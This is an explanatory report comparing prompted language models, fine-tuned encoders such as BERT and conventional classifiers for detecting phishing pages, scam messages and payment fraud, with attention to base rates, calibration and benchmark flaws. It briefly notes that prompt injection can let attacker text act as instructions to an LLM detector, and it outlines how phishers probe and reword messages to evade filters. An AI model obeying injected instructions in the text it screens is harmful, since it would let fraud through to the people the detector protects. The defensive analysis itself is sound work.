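# Language models versus conventional classifiers for detecting phishing, scams and payment fraud

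## The detectors being compared and how their errors are counted

In phishing, an attacker poses as a bank, an employer or a parcel service to get a password, a card number or a payment from the victim. Text-message scams and copied login pages use the same kind of impersonation. The fraud appears in payment records when a criminal spends with stolen card details or a deceived customer transfers the money. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) cites an FBI figure of nearly $3.05 billion lost in 2025 to business email compromise, in which the attacker poses as a colleague or a supplier.

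Email providers, browser makers and banks use software to screen for phishing, scams and payment fraud. Nearly everything the software inspects is legitimate, and fraudsters change their methods once it catches them. For about twenty-five years, the usual tool was a statistical classifier built specifically for this task. Another option is to give an email to a large language model (LLM), the kind of general text-generating model behind chatbots, and ask whether it is fraudulent. Whether that is an improvement depends on exactly which detectors one compares and which errors one counts.

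### One email, three detectors

Suppose an email with the subject "Your account is on hold" asks the recipient to confirm card details through a link within 24 hours.

A conventional classifier, meaning a model trained on labelled examples for one task, does not receive those sentences as sentences. In the set-up that Thapa, Chahal and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era*, used, a program first drops common English words and keeps a vocabulary of at most 1,000 terms. Each term gets a number, its TF-IDF score: how often the term occurs in this email, scaled up if few other emails contain it. "Confirm" and "hold" would probably score high. Word order disappears. Logistic regression, one of the classifiers they tested, then multiplies each score x by a weight w, adds everything up with a constant c and squeezes the sum into a probability:

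p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c))

This model learns only the weights and the constant, using labeled emails. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees replace the weighted sum with many small decision trees, and they can use a payment's amount or hour of day as easily as word scores. All of these models output a single score or label without an explanation.

A fine-tuned encoder receives the text itself, cut into word fragments called tokens. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. It turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding tokens, so "hold" gets different numbers in "on hold" than in "hold the door". BERT learned to do this from large amounts of unlabelled text. To turn it into a phishing detector, researchers add a small output layer and continue training on labelled emails. The output is again a probability. In *ConformalGuard*,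 Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) trained their detector this way on 26,202 emails, passing through the set three times.

An LLM receives the email together with instructions. Malik and colleagues prompt it for a label (phishing or legitimate), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason, which neither of the other families offers unaided. For the account-on-hold email, it might answer "phishing, 0.95" and point to the deadline and the request for card details. The LLM may have had no training examples for this task. Prompting it without labelled examples is called zero-shot use, and including a handful makes it few-shot.

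A language model answers in text, which a script has to turn into a decision. Malik and colleagues' script takes the model's stated confidence as the phishing probability when the label is phishing, and one minus the confidence when the label is legitimate. If it cannot find a confidence, it assumes 0.5. Some responses contain no usable answer. When Thapa and colleagues counted these as errors, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 32B, a small open model, fell by 10 percentage points. Language models also carry a security risk called prompt injection. The attacker's words enter the same stream of text as the operator's instructions, so an attacker can write text that looks like instructions to the model.

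### Why the encoder needs its own column

Researchers disagree about whether encoders such as BERT count as large language models. Jamal, Wimmer and Sarker (2023), in *An Improved Transformer-based Model for Detecting Phishing, Spam, and Ham*, fine-tuned models of the BERT family and subtitled the paper "A Large Language Model Approach". *An Explainable Transformer-based Model for Phishing Email Detection* (2024) uses the same subtitle for its work with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which reached 98.48% accuracy in testing. *SecureNet* (2024), however, contrasts DeBERTa, another encoder, with large language models in its full title.

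Both usages are defensible. BERT and GPT share the transformer architecture, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists encoder-only models such as BERT as one of three main types of LLM. It also notes that BERT outputs numerical representations rather than the next word.

How a detector is classified can change which family performs best, though. *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) tested a linear classifier, a small neural network, a fine-tuned encoder and a zero-shot LLM (Gemini 2.5 Pro) on phishing web pages, and the encoder had the best average precision. Language models therefore win if the encoder counts as a language model but lose if it counts as a trained classifier. This report treats the encoder as a third family and uses "LLM" to mean a general text-generating model that is prompted for a verdict.

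The encoder in that comparison had trained on labelled phishing pages and the LLM had not, which Dalton and colleagues name as the main reason the LLM did worse. Comparisons between "BERT" and "an LLM" are often like this, with only one of the models trained on labelled data. Architecture does seem to matter as well. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) trained encoders and text generators with the same recipe and data, and an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a generator with 1 billion on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. Both models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and the result may not carry over to the largest ones. The practical case for encoders is clearer. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), they matched and often beat prompted LLMs, with cost and latency (the wait for a verdict) roughly 10 to 100 times lower.

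### Four outcomes and the base rate

Any detector that gives a yes-or-no answer, whether a language model or a conventional classifier, can produce two kinds of correct result and two kinds of error. Suppose one million emails arrive, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are phishing, and the detector catches 95% of the phishing emails and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Phishing | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
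| Flagged | 950 (true positives) | 9,990 (false positives) |
| Let through | 50 (false negatives) | 989,010 (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of phishing emails that the detector flags, here 950 of 1,000, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate emails that it flags, here 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged emails that are phishing, here 950 of 10,940, or 8.7%, so more than nine in ten alarms are false.

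Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 99.0% for this detector. A detector that flags nothing whatever would score 99.9%.

The general formula takes three lines. Call the recall r, the false-positive rate f and the base rate, the fraudulent share of what arrives, b. Out of N emails, bN are phishing and the detector flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are legitimate and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Precision is the true alarms divided by all alarms, and N cancels:

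precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

When fraud is rare, lowering the false-positive rate can raise precision far more than improving recall can. In the example, lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the false alarms to 999 and raises precision from 8.7% to 48.7%. Raising recall from 95% to 100% instead raises precision only to 9.1%. For 90% of alarms to be genuine at 95% recall, the detector could raise only about 106 false alarms among 999,000 legitimate emails, a false-positive rate near 0.01%.

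*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the base-rate argument in security to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection, and says there is still no clear understanding of what counts as a "low" false-alarm rate. Even a very low rate can leave most alerts false when attacks are rare. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019), which studies phishing sent from hijacked accounts inside a company, reports a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.00038% but a precision of only 23.1% on organisations it had not been trained on.

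Yet many tests use a mix of phishing and legitimate emails that no inbox has. Of the 1,500 emails in Malik and colleagues' test, 740 were phishing. The detector in the table would have a precision of 99% on a set that was half phishing. Unlike precision, recall and the false-positive rate carry over from one setting to another, as long as the emails within each class stay similar.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked this on real data from a different field. They ran one detector of market-moving economic announcements over three sets of candidate dates. Precision averaged 95.5% in the two sets where most dates were real announcements, but was 18.3% in the set where about a tenth were, close to the 17.7% the formula had predicted. They point out that a test with a high share of positives gives almost no information about false alarms, because precision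 stays near 100% however bad f is.

The base rate also depends on where the detector is placed. Phishing makes up a smaller share of mail that has passed a blocklist than of raw mail. In a cascade, where a model that needs little compute forwards only doubtful items to one that needs more, the second model receives a much higher share of fraud than the inbox does.

F1, one of two summary numbers in most published comparisons, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. It means little unless the base rate is reported with it. The detector in the table has an F1 of 0.16, but it would score 0.97 on a test set split evenly between malicious and legitimate cases.

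Average precision measures how well a detector ranks items, without using a fixed cut-off. Suppose a detector ranks four emails from most to least suspicious, and they are actually phishing, legitimate, phishing and legitimate, in that order. Precision is 1 at the first phishing email and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. Like precision, average precision falls as fraud gets rarer. The popular ROC AUC is the chance that a random fraudulent item ranks above a random legitimate one, and it doesn't depend on how rare fraud is. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) describes a hypothetical defence whose precision falls from 47.6% to 0.9% as attacks go from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, while its ROC AUC would not change.

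### Scores, thresholds and the cost of a mistake

Most detectors return a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before anything happens. The sensible cut-off depends on what errors cost. Let a false alarm cost C_FP and a missed fraud C_FN, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of fraud is p, flagging the item costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average and letting it through costs p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

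flag when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general formula for the threshold that also allows correct decisions to have costs. If a false alarm costs 5, a miss costs 95 and correct decisions cost nothing, the threshold is 5 / (5 + 95), or 5%. An email with a 10% chance of being phishing has an expected cost of 9.5 if let through and 4.5 if flagged, so it should be flagged even though it is probably legitimate. At a 3% chance, the expected costs are 2.85 and 4.85, so the email should be let through.

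The same ratio determines whether a detector is worth running at all, and even one with low precision can be if false alarms cost little enough. A detector saves money if its precision exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). With a false alarm costing 5 and a missed phishing email costing 95, that threshold is 5%, so the detector with 8.7% precision is worth running. Its errors cost 54,700, compared with 95,000 for letting all 1,000 phishing emails through. If a false alarm cost 10 instead, the detector's errors would cost 104,650, which is worse than having no detector.

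The rule works only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the emails it gives a 5% chance of being phishing turn out to be phishing. A common measure, expected calibration error, is computed by sorting emails into bins by score and averaging the gaps between each bin's average score and its actual share of phishing, with larger bins counting for more. In Malik and colleagues' test of November 2026, Jev 1.13, a commercial model that returns a typed decision instead of prose, had the lowest error of four systems, at 0.159, or about 16 percentage points. The other three were Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Llama 4 Maverick. All four received only fields such as the sender, the subject line and a count of spelling errors, not the body of the email, so the figures may understate the performance of models whose strength is reading.

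A well-calibrated classifier becomes miscalibrated when the base rate changes. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails scores the account-on-hold email at 0.95, which is odds of 19 to 1. In an inbox with 0.1% phishing, the starting odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 19 to 999 and the probability of phishing is 1.9%, below the 5% threshold. An operator who flagged the email based on the uncorrected score would accept an expected loss of 4.9 to avoid one of 1.8. Flagging would reduce the expected loss only if the score were above 0.981. Elkan proves the general form of this correction, assuming that only the proportions have changed and that phishing emails look as they did in training.

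LLM scores also take too few distinct values. When Bista and colleagues had three models score the same public emails, the fine-tuned BERT produced 1,176 distinct scores, while Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) produced 11 and GPT-4o (2024) produced 10. A threshold can only fall in the gaps between those values. The researchers chose a threshold on validation data to keep the false-positive rate at or below 1%, but Claude's rate was 4.0%. Two standard recalibration methods left that rate unchanged, because rescaling cannot separate emails that share a score.

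Setting the cut-off from the scores of 2,000 separate legitimate emails did help. Claude's false-positive rate fell to 0.8%, while its recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o kept only 56.4% recall. Averaging three answers per email raised that to 73.2% but tripled the number of calls. BERT had 99.5% recall with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. The comparison favoured BERT, which had trained on emails from the same collections. A simple word-based model could tell which collection an email came from 97.7% of the time, so BERT may partly have learned to recognise sources. This does not affect how coarse the LLM scores are.

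The harm from a false alarm varies widely with the setting. In company email, it can take up an analyst's time or keep a legitimate message from arriving. Bista and colleagues describe a team that handles 50,000 emails a day. A false-positive rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate messages to review daily, and a rate of 1.5% sends about 750, but a balanced test would barely show the difference. The harm also depends on the recipient. According to *SOK* (2019), a review of phishing research, losing a real email can be worse for an expert, who would spot the phishing anyway, while a missed phishing email may be worse for a beginner.

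In web browsing, a false alarm blocks a user from a legitimate website. Dalton and colleagues write that such blocks must be rare and that the detector should ideally decide within a few hundred milliseconds.

In payments, a false alarm means refusing a good customer. In Elkan's example, that causes $20 worth of annoyance, stopping a fraudster brings a $20 benefit, and an honest purchase earns the bank 2% of the amount. The bank should then refuse a $50 purchase when the chance of fraud is above about 23%, and a $1,000 purchase when it is above about 4%. By the same reasoning, *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) treats a €1,000 bank transfer as fraudulent at an estimated probability of 10%. A bank can accept many more false alarms if it phones to confirm a large transfer instead of refusing it outright.

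### Opponents who test the filter

The first widely used statistical spam filters, around the turn of the century, relied on naive Bayes. This method counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then multiplies the ratios as if words occurred independently. As Elkan notes, its rankings tend to be right, but its probabilities are too extreme. Spammers soon learned to misspell words common in spam and add words common in legitimate mail. *Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, analysed the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary.

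Concept drift is any change over time in what fraudulent or legitimate items look like, whether or not an attacker causes it. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) separates changes in how common the features are, P(x), from changes in how likely an item with given features is to be fraudulent, P(y|x). Parcel notices become more common before Christmas, which changes P(x). If a bank starts putting links in its genuine messages, P(y|x) changes, because a link in a message that claims to be from that bank is then weaker evidence of fraud. Both kinds of change can happen together.

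Deliberate evasion is a narrower kind of change. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, give it three features: only the malicious items change, they change in response to the particular classifier in use, and the change is meant to defeat it. In their simulated attack, the attacker submits variations of one sample to the detector, keeps those classified as legitimate, then blends and perturbs them into a large batch of new attacks. The attacker needs to see only the detector's classifications, without knowing how it works. A phisher with a test mailbox can do much the same by hand, rewording the account-on-hold email until it reaches the inbox.

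Ordinary drift and evasion require different defences. For drift, the detector needs fresh data. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) describes a detector at the email security company Barracuda that recounts phishing and clean mail from each sending address over a sliding window of recent days. Over nearly five months, it increased the number of phishing emails flagged each day by 3–5%. Retraining can fail against evasion. Sethi and Kantardzic note that if attackers imitate legitimate mail so closely that the two overlap on every feature the classifier uses, the defender has to find new features.

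Researchers usually shuffle a collection, train the detector on perhaps 80% of it and test on the rest. With phishing, the shuffle puts messages from one campaign, or pages from one ready-made phishing kit, in both the training and test sets. It also means that a detector can be trained on messages from March and tested on messages from February. The score then overstates how well the detector would do on next month's mail. A time-ordered split trains on the earlier items and tests on the later ones. Dalton and colleagues use this kind of split and also delete test pages that closely resemble a training page. As *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out, the two kinds of split measure different things, and anyone about to put a detector into service needs the time-ordered result.

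*HTMLPhish* (2019) reports a phishing-page detector that was 98% accurate on the collection it was trained on and 93% accurate on pages gathered later. The error rate more than tripled, from 2% to 7%, although some of that increase is probably due to ordinary overfitting.

A zero-shot LLM has no training split to order by date, but it matters when the model itself was trained. Bista and colleagues' test drew on public email collections, including some from 2003 and 2006, that may well be in the training data of a model trained on large amounts of web text. A fair test of an LLM's future performance needs items newer than the model. Even such a test doesn't measure resistance to evasion, because the phishing in any archive was written to get past the filters running at the time, before anyone had tried to get past the one under test.

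## Phishing web pages at realistic base rates

The link in a phishing email usually leads to a web page, often a copy of a bank's login form, so software that misses the email can still stop the fraud by detecting the page. *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (Goldenits, König and colleagues, 2025) lists six earlier studies that tested LLMs on such pages, with F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.99. In each study, between a third and a half of the pages were phishing.

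PhreshPhish, a benchmark that Dalton and colleagues built at the software company OpenText, comes much closer to ordinary browsing. It holds more than 600,000 pages from July 2024 to December 2025. The researchers took phishing addresses from three reporting services and loaded each one in a real browser within minutes of the report, because phishing sites often go offline quickly or show a harmless page to visitors that look like scanners. The legitimate addresses come from the browsing records of more than six million users of the security software Webroot, and from Google results for the brands that phishers imitate most.

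### Bad labels and realistic mixtures

If a crawler visits a phishing page after it has been taken down, it saves a takedown notice or a "404 Not Found" message and labels it as phishing. To remove such pages, Dalton and colleagues first discarded all pages with titles such as "Access Forbidden" or "Account Suspended". They then grouped similar pages, and a person reviewed one page from each group. The decision to keep or reject that page also applied to its close neighbours.

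They ran the same procedure on two older public collections, one released by Aljofey and colleagues in 2022 and the other called Crawling2024, spending about an hour of human time on each. They rejected 65.5% of the phishing samples in one and 43.8% in the other. These are rough estimates because a single decision can cover many pages, but even half as many bad samples would be a serious problem. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) also lists dead, duplicate and incomplete links as common faults in public phishing data.

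Bad labels can favor trained classifiers over zero-shot LLMs. A classifier trained on one of these collections can learn to label error pages as phishing, which counts as correct because the test set has the same fault. A zero-shot LLM that correctly calls a takedown notice harmless is marked wrong.

Dalton and colleagues built 975 benchmark sets from the most recent 30% of the pages, after removing near-copies of training pages. The sets have base rates of 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5%. They all use the same legitimate pages but differ in which phishing pages are mixed in. At 0.05%, one page in 2,000 is phishing, so a set contains only a few dozen phishing pages. The choice of those pages could change the result a lot, so they average over many sets.

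### Four detectors at one phishing page in 2,000

The simplest of the four detectors is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features much as logistic regression does. Its features are short runs of characters from the address and the page's HTML, plus a few dozen hand-designed measurements such as the length of the address and the number of elements on the page. The second detector is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units. It takes 300,000 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a particular run of characters or HTML tags occurs.

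The encoder is gte-large, a BERT-style model. Dalton and colleagues trained it further with two passes over the raw addresses and HTML, which took about 27 hours. The LLM is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. It received the address and shortened HTML, with instructions to look for signs of deception and return a verdict, a risk score and a one-sentence reason.

| Detector | Average precision, 24% phishing | Average precision, 0.05% phishing | Precision at 90% recall, 0.05% phishing | Implied false-positive rate |
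|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.955 | 0.223 | 0.015 | 3.0% |
| Small neural network | 0.961 | 0.251 | 0.016 | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 0.978 | 0.605 | 0.089 | 0.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | 0.922 | 0.100 | 0.039 | 1.1% |

When 24% of pages are phishing, all four detectors look good and are within six points of each other. When 0.05% are, the encoder's average precision is six times Gemini's. At that lower rate, with thresholds low enough for 90% recall, even the encoder raises about 11 alarms for each phishing page it catches, compared with about 26 for Gemini and 67 for the linear classifier.

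The last column comes from solving the earlier precision formula for the false-positive rate f, given precision P, recall r and base rate b:

f = rb(1 − P) / (P(1 − b))

The encoder's false positive rate is 0.9 × 0.0005 × 0.911 / (0.089 × 0.9995), or 0.46%. All three models would wrongly block pages too often to be tolerable in a browser. Someone who opens 100 unfamiliar but legitimate pages a day would be wrongly blocked about every other day with the encoder, once a day with Gemini and three times a day with the linear classifier.

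These estimates of the false-positive rate are slightly too low. The rate at a given threshold should not depend on the share of phishing in the set, yet the same calculation on the 24% mix gives higher rates of 3.3% for the linear classifier, 0.74% for the encoder and 2.0% for Gemini. The averaging is probably responsible. When a set has few phishing pages, the threshold for 90% recall varies between draws. A strict threshold raises the mean precision by more than a lax one lowers it, so the false-positive rate calculated from that mean is too low. On either calculation, Gemini raises two to three times as many false alarms as the encoder, but fewer than the linear classifier.

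### Why Gemini trails on average precision

At 90% recall, Gemini is more than twice as precise as the linear classifier and the small neural network, but its average precision is less than half of theirs. Average precision covers the whole ranking, including the pages a detector is most confident about. The linear classifier's average precision is 0.223, far above its precision of 0.015 at 90% recall, so it must recognise some phishing pages very well and the rest very badly. Gemini's precision varies less and is low throughout.

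Tied scores are the likely cause. The paper's appendix describes Gemini's risk score as a number from 1 to 10, while the prompt printed there specifies one from 0.0 to 1.0. LLMs tend to cluster their scores on either scale, as Claude and GPT-4o did with emails. In the first version of the benchmark, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Dalton and colleagues added a little random noise to the LLM's scores to get a smooth precision-recall curve, which they would hardly have needed to do unless many pages shared scores. Goldenits and colleagues' results show the same pattern. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to rate 40 pages from 0 to 10, five times each, 167 of the 200 ratings were either 2 or 8.

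A hypothetical example shows how much this matters when phishing is rare. Suppose an LLM gives its top score to 60% of phishing pages and 0.3% of legitimate ones. In a set where 0.05% of pages are phishing, only 9% of the pages with that score are phishing. No threshold gives higher precision. Suppose another detector has finely graded scores, and one threshold flags 30% of phishing pages and 0.03% of legitimate ones. Its precision at that threshold is 33%, regardless of how it ranks the remaining pages.

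The choice between Gemini and the simpler models depends on where the operator sets the threshold. Software that blocks pages automatically can act only on those ranked most likely to be phishing, and at that end of the ranking the simpler models are better than Gemini and the encoder is best. If the operator wants to catch nearly all the phishing and send it for further review, Gemini would send far fewer legitimate pages than the linear classifier.

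### Which way the test leans

Gemini was given no labelled examples and only part of each page. To shorten the input, a program removed scripts and styling and kept paragraphs, links, images, headings and lists. Dalton and colleagues don't mention forms among the elements kept. If that list is complete, Gemini classified fake login pages without their login fields. In *PhishLang*, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) kept forms, input fields and scripts for their own detector, after two researchers had gone through 500 phishing pages by hand. They describe forms as the main way that phishing pages capture sensitive data.

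The trained detectors could also learn differences that come from how the researchers collected the two classes. At least half of the phishing addresses have nothing after the domain name except perhaps a slash, while three-quarters of the legitimate ones continue for 17 characters or more. A detector trained on this data can improve its score by treating home pages as suspicious, which would cause false alarms on the many legitimate home pages people visit. To protect users' privacy, the researchers also removed query strings, the part of an address after a question mark, from the legitimate class, but they appear to have left them in the phishing class. The median phishing page has about 35,000 characters of HTML and the median legitimate page about 250,000. Some of that difference is genuine, because a fake login page doesn't need much code. A zero-shot model isn't trained on this data,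 so it can't learn any of these differences, genuine or not.

The benchmark's difficulty filter favours Gemini. Dalton and colleagues removed a random portion of the phishing pages that the three trained detectors, on average, scored above 0.85, without considering Gemini's scores. The removed pages were therefore easy for the trained detectors but not necessarily for Gemini, so removing them probably lowered the trained detectors' results more. The researchers also left out 52 pages for which Gemini returned no score because of prohibited content. That is too few to change the results, though a deployed system would need a rule for such pages.

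PhreshPhish may understate conventional classifiers too, because it has no results for tree-based or boosted models. *Explainable Machine Learning for Phishing Detection on Heterogeneous Datasets with MCP-Enabled Deployment* (2026) reports that these models consistently beat linear ones on four phishing datasets. The net effect of all this is unclear. The encoder's lead is most believable for an operator who, like OpenText, has hundreds of thousands of recent labelled pages from the same sources as the pages it will classify.

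The choice of LLM also matters a great deal. In the first version of the benchmark, GPT-4o-mini had an average precision of 0.022 at a base rate of 0.05%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.100 on the extended data, more than four times as high. Between the two versions, the linear classifier fell from 0.571 to 0.223 and the encoder from 0.777 to 0.605. The test pages changed along with the LLM, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of a better model. Gemini 2.5 Pro is more than a year old, and no PhreshPhish score for a 2026 model seems to have appeared. A current model would probably narrow the gap, though it's unclear by how much.

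### Judging a page by its address

Some detectors look only at a page's address, so they can classify the page before it loads. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested three LLMs this way in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection*, which they presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. They gave GPT-4o (2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) and Grok 3 Beta (2025) 10,000 addresses, half of them phishing, first without examples and then with six. All three were more accurate with examples, and Grok did best, going from 89.1% to 94.1%.

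With six examples in the prompt, Grok was more accurate on the balanced test but would be less suitable for a browser. The number of phishing addresses it missed fell from 950 to 248, but the number of legitimate addresses it flagged rose from 132 to about 346. At a base rate of 0.05%, its precision would fall from 1.5% to 0.7%. Claude made fewer errors of both kinds. Its false alarms fell from about 633 to 237, which is still 4.7% of legitimate addresses.

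The published table obscures this because its precision and recall columns are labelled as averages over the two classes, but the numbers match the legitimate class alone. Claude's "recall" of 95.3%, the highest with six examples, is therefore the share of legitimate addresses it let through.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari also tried sets with 1% phishing and describe the models as robust there. Their precision figures are averages over the two classes, which raises them, because precision on legitimate addresses is close to 100% when nearly all addresses are legitimate. Without the legitimate class, zero-shot precision on phishing was about 7% for Claude in its worse run and 28% for Grok in its better one. Even in the best case, about seven in ten alarms were false, at a base rate 20 times the lowest one in PhreshPhish. Each set had 1,000 addresses, only ten of them phishing, so one more detection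 adds ten percentage points to recall.

*From Feature-Enhanced Url Phishing Detection to Explainable Multi-Agent Email Phishing Detection* (Yadav, 2026) compared prompted LLMs with a trained classifier, which Hasan and BusiReddyGari did not do. The best of nine LLMs reached an F1 of 94.09% on web addresses, slightly below the 95.35% of a random forest. Adding features computed from the address to the prompt helped the weaker LLMs a lot but made the stronger ones worse.

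Ambrosino, Atzori and colleagues (2026), in *Phishing Detection in Web Domains*, report the opposite ranking. GPT-4o made no errors, and the best conventional classifier was 98% accurate. Both tests used addresses from PhiUSIIL, as Hasan and BusiReddyGari did, but the researchers tested the LLMs on only 200 addresses and the classifiers on a fifth of the full collection of more than 230,000. In a separate test on 10,000 PhiUSIIL addresses, GPT-4o was only 87.5% accurate without examples in the prompt. The prompts differed, and Ambrosino and colleagues let the model write long explanations, which may account for part of the gap between GPT-4o's two results.

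A perfect score on such a small test means very little. If a detector makes no mistakes on 100 legitimate addresses, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If 0.05% of addresses are phishing, a 3% false-positive rate means a precision of 1.6%, even if the detector catches every phishing address. To show that the false-positive rate is below 0.01%, a researcher would need to test about 30,000 legitimate addresses without a false alarm.

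The legitimate addresses also need to be hard enough to distinguish from phishing ones. *URL-Phish* (2026), a collection of 116,600 addresses, takes its legitimate ones from universities, government bodies and top-ranked sites. A detector can do well on those by recognising a university's address, but that doesn't help it classify a plumber's website or a small online shop.

### Small models on local machines

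An organisation may prefer to run a small model on its own machines to avoid sending its employees' browsing to an outside company. Goldenits and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The main test used 1,000 pages, half of them phishing, with each page cut to at most 5% of its HTML.

Six of the 15 models did not go on to the full test because, in a trial run, they too often failed to return an answer in the required format. Of the other nine, Llama 3.3 70B had the best F1, at 0.893, with a recall of 94.8% and a precision of 84.5%. On a balanced set, these figures mean it flagged about 17% of the legitimate pages. If one page in 2,000 were phishing, fewer than three in a thousand of the pages it flagged would be phishing. Dolphin 3 8B, a smaller model, flagged only about 5% of legitimate pages but missed half of the phishing pages.

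Goldenits and colleagues defend the balanced set by arguing that an LLM judges each page separately and learns nothing from the mixture. That is true for recall and the false-positive rate, but not for F1, which they use to rank the models. The drastic shortening of the HTML may explain some of the poor result, although most of the models gave similar verdicts in the trial run when they saw up to half of the HTML. They were also general-purpose models that had not been trained for this task.

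### LLMs trained on the same pages

Saha Roy and Nilizadeh come closest to a fair comparison between an LLM and an encoder. They fine-tuned nine language models on the same collection of about 48,000 pages, including forms and scripts, and tested them on held-out pages. Llama 2 7B, an open LLM from 2023, and MobileBERT, an encoder with 25 million parameters, both had an F1 of 0.96. MobileBERT has about 280 times fewer parameters and took 0.39 seconds per page, compared with 34 seconds for Llama 2. Three other text generators had F1 scores from 0.68 to 0.88.

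Training on labelled pages therefore seems to have closed the gap between the LLM and the encoder without putting the LLM ahead. However, the models were given only the first 512 tokens of each page, which may have kept the larger model from using its full capacity, and the pages were not in time order. A tie in F1 on a nearly balanced set is also weak evidence of how the two would compare at realistic base rates. Llama 2 is also much weaker than the open models of late 2026.

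In a separate comparison on 5,000 pages, GPT-4 (2023) had an F1 of 0.93 without any training for the task, against 0.94 for MobileBERT. The small gap is again weak evidence of how the models compare. The pages came from the collection used to train MobileBERT, so its training data may have included some of them, and GPT-4 couldn't process the longest pages when given the full HTML.

Saha Roy and Nilizadeh then ran their detector on live traffic, which is rare in this field. From September 2023 to January 2024, the MobileBERT system checked 42.7 million domains as they appeared in a public log of new security certificates, and it flagged 25,796. They examined 2,500 of those by hand and confirmed 95.5% as phishing. That implies a base rate of at least 0.058%, almost the same as in the hardest PhreshPhish sets, and false alarms on about 0.003% of all domains.

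PhreshPhish's encoder had a precision of only 8.9% at a similar base rate, but with its threshold set low enough to catch 90% of the phishing. Nobody knows the recall for the live scan. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh looked for misses by running all the domains through VirusTotal, a service that combines many security scanners, and confirmed 261 phishing sites that their system had missed. This count excludes phishing sites that both VirusTotal and their system missed, and there may have been many. Google's Safe Browsing list, for instance, contained only about half of the ordinary phishing sites in the scan when the system found them. Still, the scan shows that a small encoder can run at a realistic base rate with few false alarms, if the operator accepts an unknown number of misses.

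Of the 261 known misses, 118 were in Japanese, Spanish, German or Italian, languages with few examples in the training data. An automatic translation step recovered 115 of them. A general LLM can already read all four languages, which is an advantage over an encoder trained mostly on English pages. A single score for a whole test set can hide this advantage.

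## Scam messages unlike the training data

The best argument for using an LLM is that it can recognise a fraud before anyone has labelled examples of it. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu and Butler, 2026) collects scam messages that people posted on Reddit. The collection has no fake toll-road or vehicle-licensing notices from before 2023, 25 from 2023 and 1,232 from 2025. A classifier trained in 2022 would have had no examples of these texts, though it might catch some that shared words with older scams. An LLM's training text covers toll roads, late fees and scams in general, so it may flag the first such message as suspicious.

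### BERT and Llama on a security company's messages

*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani et al., 2026) compared nine LLMs with a fine-tuned BERT. The researchers gathered 2,742 messages, mostly as screenshots, and extracted the text. They took 1,270 from a Reddit forum where people ask whether something is a scam, and 615 from Google image searches such as "hi mom scams". The other 857 came from paid online workers who had been asked for legitimate messages. Annotators labelled 1,295 messages as scam, 645 as clean and 802 as uncertain, meaning even an expert could not decide without more information, such as the sender's address.

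The LLMs ranged from Mistral 7B (2023) to OpenAI's o1 (2024), which the paper calls "ChatGPT 4o1". The researchers used a plain prompt to have each LLM choose one of the three labels. They trained BERT on 1,200 of the messages (400 from each class) and tested it on 300 others (100 from each class). They then ran BERT and Llama 3.1 70B (2024) on 59,991 messages held by a security company.

The main score is micro-F1, which pools the errors of all three classes before computing precision and recall. Each mistake counts as a false positive for the class the model chose and a false negative for the correct class, so precision equals recall and micro-F1 is the share of messages classified correctly. BERT's score fell from 0.59 on its own test set to 0.393 on the company's messages. Llama scored 0.610 on the 2,742 messages and 0.596 on the company's.

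These scores depend on how common each class is. Scams make up 52% of the company's messages, so a detector that labelled every message a scam would score 0.52 there, well above BERT and only eight points below Llama. Average recall removes this effect by calculating the share of correct labels separately for scams, clean messages and uncertain messages, then averaging the three.

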